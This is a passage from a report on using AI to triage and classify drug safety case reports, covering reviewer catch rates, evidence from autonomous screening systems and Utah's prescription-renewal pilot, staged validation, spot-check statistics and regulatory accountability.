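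**Seeded errors.** A company can slip known mistakes into the queue and count how many its reviewers correct. This is the most direct way to measure *c*, and the trials with deliberate errors used it too. About 90 seeded errors are enough to estimate a catch rate of 60% to within ten percentage points. The errors should resemble real mistakes and include many omissions, and the company must remove every one before the case goes to a regulator.

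Seeding may also make reviewers more alert, because mistakes become more common, but it may make them too suspicious. Suppose the machine's error rate is 1%. If seeding raises the share of errors that reviewers catch (*c*) from 40% to 60%, but also raises the share of correct outputs they wrongly override (*o*) from 1% to 2%, the error rate after review rises from 1.59% to 2.38%. A company that uses seeded errors should therefore have an expert check a sample of the overrides.

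Linking each entry to the sentence that supports it lets a reviewer check the entry in seconds, and the trial staff studied by Gallifant and colleagues valued this feature. But citations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In the dermatology study, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the citations supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did.

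The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign citations at random, so wrong answers that seem well supported may simply belong to harder questions. Still, CORA was right only 65.8% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found no supporting citation, compared with 92.9% when they found one. This is a good reason to send cases with a missing or irrelevant source passage to a more careful review, although source passages do not help with omissions.

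Evidence suggests that giving reviewers a written rationale may not help them spot the machine's bad reasoning. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Explanations can also increase over-reliance, although *Trusting the Tool* notes that they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an algorithm as its answers become harder to verify.

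A long explanation also gives the reviewer more to remember and less time for the original report. A short one, such as "Hospital stay: 'kept me in for four nights'", is much easier to check than three fluent paragraphs on why a medicine probably did not cause liver failure. A tired reviewer may also take the length of those paragraphs as a sign of care. A company should keep explanations short and test whether they raise the catch rate before adding them to the screen.

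The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users understand how well a system performs. If testing shows that the software misses one hospital stay in eight when patients describe it in everyday language, telling reviewers this would help them know where to look. An overall accuracy of 99% is the wrong figure to give them, because it encourages them to accept everything.

Reviewers cannot catch errors in documents they don't have time to read. False alarms add to their workload, as they did for the assessors in the PROTECT evaluation of duplicates. Liu and colleagues estimate that about 80% of their model's alerts were correct when 29% of prescriptions were inappropriate, but that only about 35% would be correct if 5% of prescriptions were inappropriate.

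None of these studies compared different limits on the number of cases reviewed per hour, so they do not support any particular limit. A company can find its own limit by seeding errors at several workloads and seeing where the catch rate begins to fall. If every case contains one error, and reviewers catch 60% of errors at 12 cases an hour and 30% at 30, they catch fewer errors per case at the faster pace but more per hour (9 rather than 7.2).

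The cap should therefore depend on the share of errors that reviewers miss. If the company cannot staff a full review at that pace, it should send reviewers fewer cases, chosen by risk.

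## What triage and autonomous systems have done in other medical decisions

A breast screening trial in Sweden tested selective review on more than 100,000 women, using a risk score to decide how many radiologists read each scan. Some products for eye screening and chest X-rays give a result without a specialist. Utah is testing an AI system that renews prescriptions.

### Mammograms: one reader or two

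Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this routine or to one where software first scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. About 90% of the scans went to a single radiologist, as *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports. That averages 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, or 45% fewer, close to the 44.2% reduction the trial measured.

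The detection rates below come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, and the other results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026).

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
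| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the new routine if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in these cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the routine passed. The result does not establish the 12% fall in AusDoc's headline, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* calls the reduction non-significant.

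The new routine found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may have helped some women, while others may have had a cancer that would never have harmed them. The European panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

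The software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from triage. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim check on 80,033 women that gave early evidence that detection had not declined. The interval-cancer result did not appear until January 2026, about three years after recruitment ended in December 2022.

MASAI is good evidence for varying the amount of human review by risk, but not for closing cases that no person has read, because at least one radiologist read every scan. The saving also depended on starting with two readers per scan. A company that has two people check every case report could copy the design, but one that reads each report once would add 10% to its work by giving the riskiest tenth a second reading.

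ScreenTrustCAD, another trial covered by *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, comes closer to testing full automation. Software alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (interval 0.93 to 1.04). But radiologists also read the same scans, so no woman depended on the software alone.

### Eye screening without a specialist

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

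The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. It excludes people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, who need a specialist anyway.

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the device on 900 people at ten primary care sites. An independent reading centre made the reference diagnoses from more detailed images. Among the 819 people with complete results, the device flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5%). Of the 581 people it cleared, 25 (about 4%) had more than mild retinopathy.

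That miss rate is tolerable partly because retinopathy usually develops slowly and the patient should be back within a year. But if software wrongly closes a case report, the report will not be reviewed again unless someone sends new information.

Automation can also get more patients examined. In the ACCESS trial, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomised 164 young people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21. All 81 who were offered an autonomous AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic completed it, while 22% of the 83 referred to an eye specialist were examined within six months. This supports Norén's argument for automating checks that would otherwise not happen.

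However, the AI found a problem in 25 of the young people, and only 16 of them saw a specialist, so the referral could not help the other nine.

### Reporting normal chest X-rays

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink. When the software finds no abnormality on a chest X-ray, it issues a final report without a radiologist's review. It leaves every other image to a radiologist.

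In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) ran ChestLink on X-rays of 1,529 patients from Danish hospitals and compared its answers with those of specialist chest radiologists. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%), including 616 of the 617 with critical findings, but cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones.

The software would have closed 130 X-rays, or 8.5% of the total, and 10 of those 130 (one in thirteen) were abnormal. The proportion was this high despite a sensitivity of 99.1% because nearly three-quarters of all the X-rays were abnormal.

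The hospitals' own reports had identified only 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays. This comparison probably overstates the software's advantage, since radiologists may deliberately leave out harmless or long-known findings.

In a second Danish study, published in 2024, Plesner and colleagues set another product's cutoff so that it missed as many abnormal X-rays as the hospitals' reports did. But the software missed critical findings in 2.2% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 1.1% for the reports. A company that compares software with its own staff should therefore compare how serious the missed cases are as well as how many there are.

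Both studies were retrospective. They estimated what would have happened if the software had reported X-rays alone, after radiologists had already reported them.

### Utah's prescription renewals

On 6 January 2026, Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the first state-approved US programme in which AI takes part in prescription renewal decisions. Doctronic is a health technology company that also offers video visits with doctors. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. It lasts 12 months, and the state can extend it once by up to another 12.

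A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. It passes unclear cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one.

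| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes the first phase differently, as a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The approved list has about 190 medicines in at least nine classes, so this would mean at least 2,250 reviews. If the limit were instead 250 patients in total, each medicine would have between one and two patients on average, and some of the riskier ones might have none.

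Becker's reports that Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. The agreement does not require this insurance but preserves patients' right to seek legal remedies. Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Slides from the State of Utah later listed updated liability terms among the pilot's improvements.

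### What has happened in Utah since January

In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board's 11 doctors complained that nobody had consulted them before the state approved the pilot, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The state declined. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the policy office judged the system to be operating safely and pointed to the physicians' oversight.

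The state then published results from the first five months, summarised in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals overcautious.

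Of every 1,000 requests, the AI would have renewed about 65 that a physician wanted to hold. In the third phase, physicians would see only about three to seven of those 65, and only after the renewal had gone to the pharmacy. An earlier status page for the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and covering about three months, rated the reported disagreements as minor to moderate risks at most. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident by then.

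These results are encouraging but limited. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, although the state has started an independent review. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could have agreed with a dangerous renewal if the AI had failed to ask about a new symptom. According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, but, as with causality assessment, agreement does not show that either was right.

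The pilot was still in its first phase in mid-2026, so its results do not yet show what happens when nobody checks a renewal in advance. Doctronic's earlier study of 500 urgent-care visits does not show this either, because it tested a different task. In that study, which the company's founders co-wrote, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases.

The main clinical objection is that a renewal may be less routine than it looks. The American College of Physicians warns that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening illness or a complication of the medicine. If the woman in the invented liver case asked for another 90 days of her tablet, a dispensing record would show that she collects it on time, but not that her liver enzymes have risen.

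In its memorandum, the state concedes that such gaps matter most for long-term illnesses, which are what the pilot covers. It still recommends encouraging patients to share their health records rather than requiring it, partly because a requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor. The state also argues that the approved list leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposes requiring laboratory results for three medicines that prevent clots and for the diuretic chlorthalidone, all of which were on the list. It also proposes removing flecainide, a heart rhythm medicine, from the list.

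On 5 October, Utah announced three more clinical pilots, including a second one for prescription renewals, run by August AI. Licensed prescribers will initially review those refills before they reach the patient, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The new programme also uses outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*), which is an improvement on relying on the company's own physicians.

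### Conditions that drug safety review lacks

Of the four cases, breast and eye screening have the best evidence, and they share several conditions that make a triage or autonomous system easier to test and supervise. The comparison with drug safety below is the author's own and covers seriousness and signal dismissal separately because they differ so much.

| Condition | Breast and eye screening | Judging seriousness | Dismissing a signal |
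|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow question | Does this image show signs of one disease? | Does this report meet a legal criterion? | Does all the evidence justify further investigation? |
| A checkable outcome | Further tests or expert grading can usually settle it. | Experts can agree on most reports. | The answer may take years, or never come. |
| A defined patient group | Women aged 40 to 74 in MASAI; adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy for IDx-DR. | Any patient and any medicine, unless the company sets limits. | Anyone who takes the medicine, including groups that no trial studied. |
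| A safe referral route | A radiologist or eye specialist can examine the patient further. | A processor can read the original and call the reporter. | An evaluator can read the cases, but cannot examine most of the patients. |
| Follow-up that reveals misses | Interval cancers and repeat screening reveal many of them. | New information or an audit may reveal them. | New reports may reopen the signal, perhaps years later. |

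Chest X-ray reporting meets fewer of these conditions, because "normal" means that no important abnormality of any kind is present, and cleared patients do not routinely get a second X-ray. Utah's pilot has a defined list of medicines and a referral route, but its main published measure is agreement with physicians. Doctronic must report harms it becomes aware of, and its plan includes a yearly review of clinical outcomes. The plan does not explain how the company would find out that a patient had gone to hospital elsewhere.

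Follow-up is the hardest condition for drug safety to meet. In MASAI, a woman whose cancer was missed could be diagnosed later, and the researchers still had her scan. If software miscodes liver failure as a skin complaint, no similar later event reveals the error, because the harm has already occurred and the patient may never contact the company again. For many reports, no one ever confirms the cause. A missed signal is even harder to notice, since the only trace may be a count that is too low.

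A company can create some of the missing conditions. For example, it could use a tool for judging seriousness only on reports in one language about medicines it has sold for many years, and send all other reports to staff. Limiting the medicines would not solve the problem for signal dismissal, because the right answer would still be unknown.

### Does a case report carry lower stakes than a diagnosis?

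The same comparison can support more automation. If a radiologist misses a tumour, the patient's treatment starts late. A case report usually describes harm that has already happened, and the doctor treats the patient whether or not the manufacturer codes the report correctly. Each report is also only part of the evidence about a medicine. On this view, drug safety review could tolerate error rates that would be unacceptable in a clinic.

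For common events with established medicines, losing a few reports often doesn't hide a signal. In the earlier example of disproportionality, a medicine had 20 reports of an event and a reporting odds ratio of 10.2. If software lost two of those reports at random, the ratio would fall to about 9.2, and the pair would still stand out.

A new medicine leaves much less room for error. Suppose it has exactly three reports of liver failure, the usual minimum for screening, and the software miscodes one such report in ten. If the errors are independent, there is a 27% chance that the count will fall below the minimum. A repeated error, such as miscoding every report of yellow skin, could remove all three. Later patients could then be harmed because screening missed the problem.

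The stakes are also higher when the patient is still taking the medicine and the company's follow-up call would reveal the danger, or when a faulty batch could injure others the same week. These reports need prompt human review even if the medicine is old and the event is familiar.

The lower stakes of a single report justify more automation only where errors are scattered, other reports would compensate for them, and nobody needs urgent help. Coding headaches reported with a painkiller that has been on sale for thirty years meets all three conditions, but coding possible liver failure reported with a newly launched tablet does not.

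## Testing a system before and after human review is reduced

Before a company stops reviewing some of its cases, it needs evidence that the software's mistakes on those cases are rare and mild. It needs fresh evidence whenever the software or the reports change. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies*, a review, lists validation among the barriers that have kept adoption behind what the technology can do. A sensible order of work is:

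1. Define the context of use.
2. Set limits on errors, based on how well staff do the same task.
3. Build a reference set of cases with agreed answers and test the software on it.
4. Run the software on live cases without using its output (shadow mode).
5. Start using the output, with staff reviewing every case.
6. Reduce the review in stages.
7. Restore the review when the software breaches a limit.

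### Setting the limits

The context of use should be narrow enough that a tester knows which cases to collect. For example, "judges whether first reports in English about tablets sold for at least five years meet a seriousness criterion" is specific enough to test, but "judges seriousness" is too broad. CIOMS counts new substances, clinical trial cases and public health emergencies as high-risk contexts, so a company should exclude them until it has tested the system on them separately. Wu and colleagues point out that a general-purpose language model also needs a separate test for each task. For example, testing a model's summaries doesn't show whether it can judge seriousness.

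A company can measure how well staff do by having experts reassess a sample of finished cases without seeing the original decisions. In an invented example, staff recognise 96% of serious cases, and the company requires the software to recognise at least 95%. The software scores 97% in the test, but whether it passes depends on how many serious cases the test contained.

| Serious cases in the test | Found | 95% interval for sensitivity | Clearly above 95%? |
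|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 194 | 93.6% to 98.6% | No |
| 1,000 | 970 | 95.7% to 97.9% | Yes |

Software can meet an overall error limit while missing most of the serious cases in one language. The company therefore needs separate limits for each language and type of reporter, and a stricter one for the worst errors, such as overlooking a death. It should also test the steps together, because errors accumulate across them. CIOMS suggests checking whether the whole process, including its staff, does better than a fully manual one.

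### Building the reference set

The people who label the cases need written rules on questions such as whether, for seriousness, a night in an emergency department without admission counts as a hospital stay. Two people then label each case independently, and a third settles disagreements. CIOMS prefers labellers who don't know the model's output. Teams can reuse past decisions from the safety database as labels for free, but CIOMS warns that some may follow outdated rules and have to be left out.

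Labelling errors distort test results more when the cases that matter are rare. If 100 of 10,000 cases are serious, a single reader who wrongly marks 1% of the others as serious adds 99 false ones to the answer key, and flawless software would appear to miss about half of the serious cases. If a second reader independently makes the same kind of mistake at the same rate, both will mislabel the same non-serious case only about once. The third reader can settle the 200 or so disagreements.

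Readers' mistakes may not be independent, however. If all the readers skim long narratives, for example, they may all miss a hospital stay mentioned on page three. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of people looking for abnormal white blood cells in images, warns that bias caused by the rarity of a target can persist even when an organisation combines several people's labels. Adding a fourth and fifth reader may therefore achieve little.

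Developers should finish all their design decisions before they see the test set. CIOMS also describes a subtler leak, in which the training and test sets cover the same few medicines while the live reports cover many more. Testing on medicines whose reports were all kept out of the training data gives a better idea of how the software will perform on an unfamiliar one.

### Why tests on rare cases look too good

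If 1% of reports matter, someone has to read about 20,000 random reports to find 200 that do. Testers usually avoid this by enriching the test set, which means adding known examples. In *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, Norén, Meldau and Ellenius (2025) warn that this can cause two errors, one from an unrealistic mix of cases and one from a lack of difficult examples.

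**The mix of cases inflates precision.** The table shows results for the same software, with 95% sensitivity and specificity, on two sets of 10,000 cases.

| | Half of the cases matter | 1% of the cases matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that matter | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 4,750 | 95 |
| Wrongly flagged | 250 | 495 |
| Precision | 95% | 16% |

Testers can run the software on a random sample of live reports and have people read everything it flags. CIOMS notes that this gives a reliable estimate of precision but doesn't measure sensitivity, and that testers have to repeat or extend the test when the model changes.

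Realistic tests can show that many of a system's alerts are false. RARE25, a competition to detect early cancer in endoscopy images of Barrett's oesophagus, used a test set with a realistic share of cancers. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) reports that when the software was required to find nearly all of them, every team's precision was below 4%, which is more than 24 false alarms for each correct one. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* reports a similar problem with general-purpose language models, which had high accuracy but low precision when researchers used them to look for adrenaline overdoses in medical records.

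**Easy examples inflate sensitivity.** A tester who needs serious cases will probably search old reports for words such as "hospital" and "admitted". Software might recognise 99% of the reports that use such words but only 60% of those that describe a hospital stay in everyday language. If everyday-language reports make up 30% of real serious reports, the software's true sensitivity is about 87%. If they make up only 5% of the test set because of how the tester searched, the measured sensitivity is about 97%. The company would then expect to miss about 3 serious cases in 100 but would actually miss about 13.

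Difficult examples can come from a random sample, from audits, and from cases where a colleague corrected the first decision. Norén and colleagues also propose examining individual cases in a structured way alongside the statistics. CIOMS illustrates why with two errors that would each count as one miss for software that removes patients' names. If the software leaves in a full name that follows "Mr", users will rightly lose trust in it. If it leaves in "AF", which could be someone's initials or an abbreviation for atrial fibrillation, an expert might have done the same.

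### Shadow mode and full review

In shadow mode, the software processes every new case, but staff work as usual and don't see its answers. This tests the software on the real mix of reports, using only the text available on the day each one arrived. An expert then reads the cases where the software and the staff disagreed.

The expert should also read a random sample of the cases on which staff and the software agreed. For example, in one month both might recognise 172 serious cases, staff alone 8 and the software alone 18. If their misses were independent, the number that both missed would be about 8 × 18 / 172, or fewer than one. But a vague report is hard for both staff and the software to classify, so the real number is probably higher, and the expert can find out how much higher only by reading cases on which they agreed.

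Shadow mode can't show how staff behave once they see the software's answer, so in the next step they confirm or correct that answer in every case. The company measures the remaining error rate by having someone else judge a sample of cases from scratch, and it can use seeded errors to measure how many mistakes staff catch. According to CIOMS, organisations still have little experience of testing people and AI together in drug safety. It advises testing with people who have the same qualifications as those who will do the job.

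### Reducing the review in stages

CIOMS describes three ways to reduce review: less often, on fewer cases or in less depth. It makes sense to begin with the decisions where a mistake does the least harm. If the software wrongly calls a case serious, the company only sends a report sooner than it had to, but a serious case called non-serious can miss its deadline. An invented plan for a seriousness tool could look like this:

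| Stage | What staff review | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every case | The tool meets every limit on 1,000 serious cases |
| 2 | Every case called non-serious and a tenth of those called serious | False alarms stay within their limit for 5,000 cases |
| 3 | Non-serious calls that involve a new medicine or a borderline score, and a large random sample of the others | No serious case among 3,000 sampled |
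| 4 | The same groups, with a smaller random sample | None; the company stays here |

The company should set these numbers in advance. If managers check the results every week and move on as soon as they look good, they will sometimes move on when the good results were due to chance.

Companies also need to decide beforehand what would make them return to fuller review, such as the seriousness tool starting to miss cases in CIOMS's example. If the tool classifies a quarter of 1,000 weekly cases as non-serious and each review takes ten minutes, checking every non-serious case takes about 42 hours a week. This protects only new cases. If the last check that found no problems was 12 weeks earlier, staff should also reread the 3,000 cases classified as non-serious since then, which takes another 500 hours. A company that no longer has the staff for this work can't carry out its plan.

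### How large a spot check has to be

In the earlier example of 100,000 reports, the software closed 70,000, including 40 critical ones. A random sample of 5% of the closed reports, or 3,500, would include two critical ones on average. By the usual approximation for rare events, the chance that the sample would include none, and the check would find nothing wrong, is *e*⁻², or about 13.5%.

Finding exactly two misses doesn't settle much either, because that result is compatible with a total of about 5 to 145 misses in the whole pile. The checkers may also overlook some critical cases. If they recognise only 60% of those they review, the chance of finding no misses rises to about 30%.

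When a sample contains no misses, the "rule of three" gives an upper limit for the true rate. If the rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for a small *p* gives

***p* ≈ 3 / *n***

If checkers find no misses in 3,000 cases, the company can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 1 in 1,000. That still allows up to 70 missed cases in 70,000. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs 30,000 cases without a miss, which take 5,000 hours to read. If checkers recognise only 60% of misses, it needs 5,000 cases to show the first rate and 50,000 to show the second.

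A single miss also raises the required number of cases to about 4,750 for the same limit of 1 in 1,000. The company shouldn't discard the miss as a fluke and start counting again.

Spot checks are also slow to reveal that software has become worse. If a sample of 3,500 contains two misses on average, the company might raise an alarm at six or more, which would happen by chance in fewer than 2% of samples. If the software began to miss three times as many critical cases, samples would contain six misses on average, and only a little more than half of them would trigger the alarm.

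A company can find more misses with the same effort by checking more of the cases whose risk scores fell just below the cutoff. In the example, the 10,000 highest-scoring closed cases contained 20 of the 40 misses.

| How the company chooses 3,500 cases | Misses expected in the sample | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 70,000 | 2 | About 13.5% |
| 2,500 from the top 10,000 and 1,000 from the other 60,000 | 5.3 | Below 1% |

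To estimate the total number of misses, the company has to weight the ones it finds. Each miss in the top group counts as four, because staff checked a quarter of that group, and each miss in the low-scoring group counts as 60, because they checked 1,000 of its 60,000 reports. Risk-based sampling gives weaker evidence about the low-scoring group. Even if staff find no misses in the 1,000 reports, there could be up to 180 in the whole group, which is where reports end up when the software badly misinterprets their wording. A company should therefore use the risk-based sample to look for faults and a large random sample to support a claim that a group is safe to close.

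### Changes after launch

A system that passes every test can still fail six months later because the reports have changed. If a new medicine accounts for 5% of cases and the software misses 40% of the serious ones among them, compared with 5% for other medicines, the overall miss rate rises only from 5% to about 6.8%. Staff should review every report about the new medicine until there are enough to test the software on them separately.

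New report sources cause similar problems. Software tested on doctors' letters may do badly on messages from a patient app. The company can watch for this by tracking the language, length and origin of incoming reports and the share that the software marks as serious. With 1,000 cases a week, of which 75% are usually marked serious, chance moves the share by up to about 3 percentage points, so a fall of 5 points deserves investigation. A newly misread phrase that affects one report in 200 would change the share too little to detect.

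Vendors also update their models. CIOMS suggests keeping a set of inputs with known answers and running the model on them after every change. The company should compare the old and new versions case by case, because overall accuracy can stay the same while the errors change. For example, an update might correct 30 answers out of 1,000 but get 30 others wrong that were previously right, and those new errors could all concern liver injury. Human checks should then concentrate on whatever changed.

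A company that uses a language model should also treat a reworded instruction as an update, since Wu and colleagues list sensitivity to how instructions are worded among these models' weaknesses. They say small, single-task models fail in more stable ways that are easier to analyse, although they can also fail on new patterns.

Regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom have described a "predetermined change control plan" for medical devices that use machine learning. In it, the manufacturer sets out the changes it plans to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. CIOMS thinks the principles might also work in drug safety. Such a plan would cover retraining a coding tool every six months, but not an unannounced vendor update. After an unannounced update, the company should go back to full review or, if it can, keep the old version until it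 has tested the new one.

CIOMS recommends a period of intensive monitoring after each release. Developers can often fix ordinary software within hours, but a fault in an AI model may take much longer to fix, so extra human review may be the only quick remedy. The company should record the model version, the instructions and the output with every decision. If staff later discover that version 4 misread hospital stays, they can then find every case it handled.

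### Answers that vary from run to run

A generative language model can give different answers to the same report. Suppose a model always gets 90 of 100 cases right and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other ten right, so that chance determines whether those ten patients' reports reach the regulator on time. Its accuracy will be about 95% in every run, which looks stable, but two runs will disagree on about five cases.

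CIOMS treats stability, meaning whether a system gives the same answer each time it runs the same case, as a further measure of performance. If a system is equally likely to give either of two answers on ten of the test cases, running every case five times would expose about nine of those ten. Developers can sometimes force identical answers by fixing the random numbers that the model uses, but CIOMS points out that this doesn't make the system itself more stable, and that proprietary models may not allow it. Even with the random numbers fixed, a slight change in the patient's wording could reverse the answer.

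In live use, a company could run each case through the system two or three times and send it to a human reviewer if the answers differ. This catches uncertain cases but misses errors the system makes every time. For an inspection, keeping the original output matters more than being able to reproduce it, because a second run a year later may not show what the company relied on.

### Using AI to check AI

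Reviewers can use a second model to check 70,000 closed cases, which is more than people can read. CIOMS allows for running an independent model alongside the main one and for using language models to grade other systems' output. It says the grader should be strong and ideally distinct from the model it grades, and that people usually have to calibrate it against their own judgements.

How well a second model can check closed cases depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. A hypothetical second model might catch 80% of the misses it can interpret and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless cases, or about 700.

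| | Misses caught | Misses left |
|---|---|---|
| The models' errors are independent | 32 of 40 | 8 |
| Neither model understands the wording of 30 misses | 8 of 40 | 32 |

Even in the second row, staff find eight misses by reading about 700 cases, while a random sample of 3,500 would contain two. The second model is therefore very useful for choosing cases for human checks, but it provides poor evidence that a pile of cases is safe. Neither model detects the 32 remaining misses, so a later check by the same pair would fail to find them again. The two models in Zhou and Li's simulation often agreed on a wrong answer in this way.

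A company can measure how much a second model shares the first model's blind spots by collecting the first model's misses that people found and counting how many the second catches. The second model's accuracy on ordinary cases doesn't measure this. A different kind of checker may share fewer blind spots than another language model. For example, searching for "ward", "drip" and "ambulance" in cases classified as non-serious is crude, but it doesn't depend on how a model interprets the sentence. People should still check some randomly chosen cases, whatever the second model flags.

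### When the software has to stop

CIOMS wants companies to include AI components in their business continuity plans, which describe how a company keeps working when something fails. The vendor may have an outage or retire the model, or the company may switch the model off after finding a fault. If 1,000 cases arrive each day and the remaining staff can process 400 a day, the company will be 6,000 cases behind after ten days. Serious cases are due within 15 days.

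The backup plan should specify who processes cases by hand, where extra staff come from and which cases go first. A fixed keyword search for deaths, hospital stays and newly launched medicines can sort the queue without the AI. Keeping the last approved version of the software ready to run helps with a faulty update, but not with an outage at the vendor. The company should rehearse the plan by processing a day's cases without the software.

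CIOMS lists decommissioning as an option if faults keep returning and the extra reviews cost more than the software saves. Managers will find that decision easier if they set a cost limit before launch.

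## Who answers for an automated safety decision

Careful testing makes serious mistakes rarer but does not eliminate them. When one happens, European and American rules hold the company with the marketing authorisation (the licence to sell the medicine) responsible for reporting, whether a processor, a contractor or software made the mistake. Contracts can settle who pays for the mistake, but they cannot release the company from its duty to report.

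### One missed death

In a hypothetical example, a widow emails a company about its blood pressure tablet. She writes that her husband's skin turned yellow after five weeks on it, and adds, "I lost him on Sunday." A contractor runs the company's safety mailbox and uses a vendor's model to classify cases by seriousness. The model does not detect that the phrase reports a death and labels the case non-serious, with a confidence score of 97%. The contractor's reviewer sees the label and approves it eleven seconds after opening the case.

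The email arrives on 1 June. The tablet's label does not mention fatal liver injury, so the company has to report the case in the EU and the US within 15 days, by 16 June. Instead, the case goes into the European queue for non-serious reports, due on 30 August. On 10 August, a physician working on another liver case reads the email, and the company reports the death 55 days late.

The US rule in eCFR requires the company to promptly review all safety information it receives from any source, with no exception for faulty software. The company must also have written procedures for receiving and evaluating reports. If software misses a report and the procedures still describe a nurse reading every email, an inspector may find a second breach in addition to the late report.

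After finding the email, the company must investigate the death promptly and keep a record of unsuccessful attempts to learn more. Reporting the case is not an admission that the tablet killed the man, and the rule explicitly allows the company to deny that it is one. A company therefore has little legal reason to set its software to classify doubtful cases as non-serious.

A company that sells medicines in the EU needs a qualified person for pharmacovigilance, who lives and works in the EU and is responsible for setting up and maintaining the company's safety system. Article 10 of the EU's 2012 implementing regulation covers this person's qualifications and responsibilities. UK law mirrors that article, according to *Guidance on qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance (QPPV)* from the MHRA, the British medicines regulator. The company must give the qualified person enough authority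 to influence how the system works.

The qualified person should have known that a model was classifying reports by seriousness, how many serious cases it missed in testing, and who could switch it off, though nobody expects them to have read the widow's email. If the contractor introduced the model without telling the qualified person, they were responsible for a system they did not know about, and the company would have to explain why.

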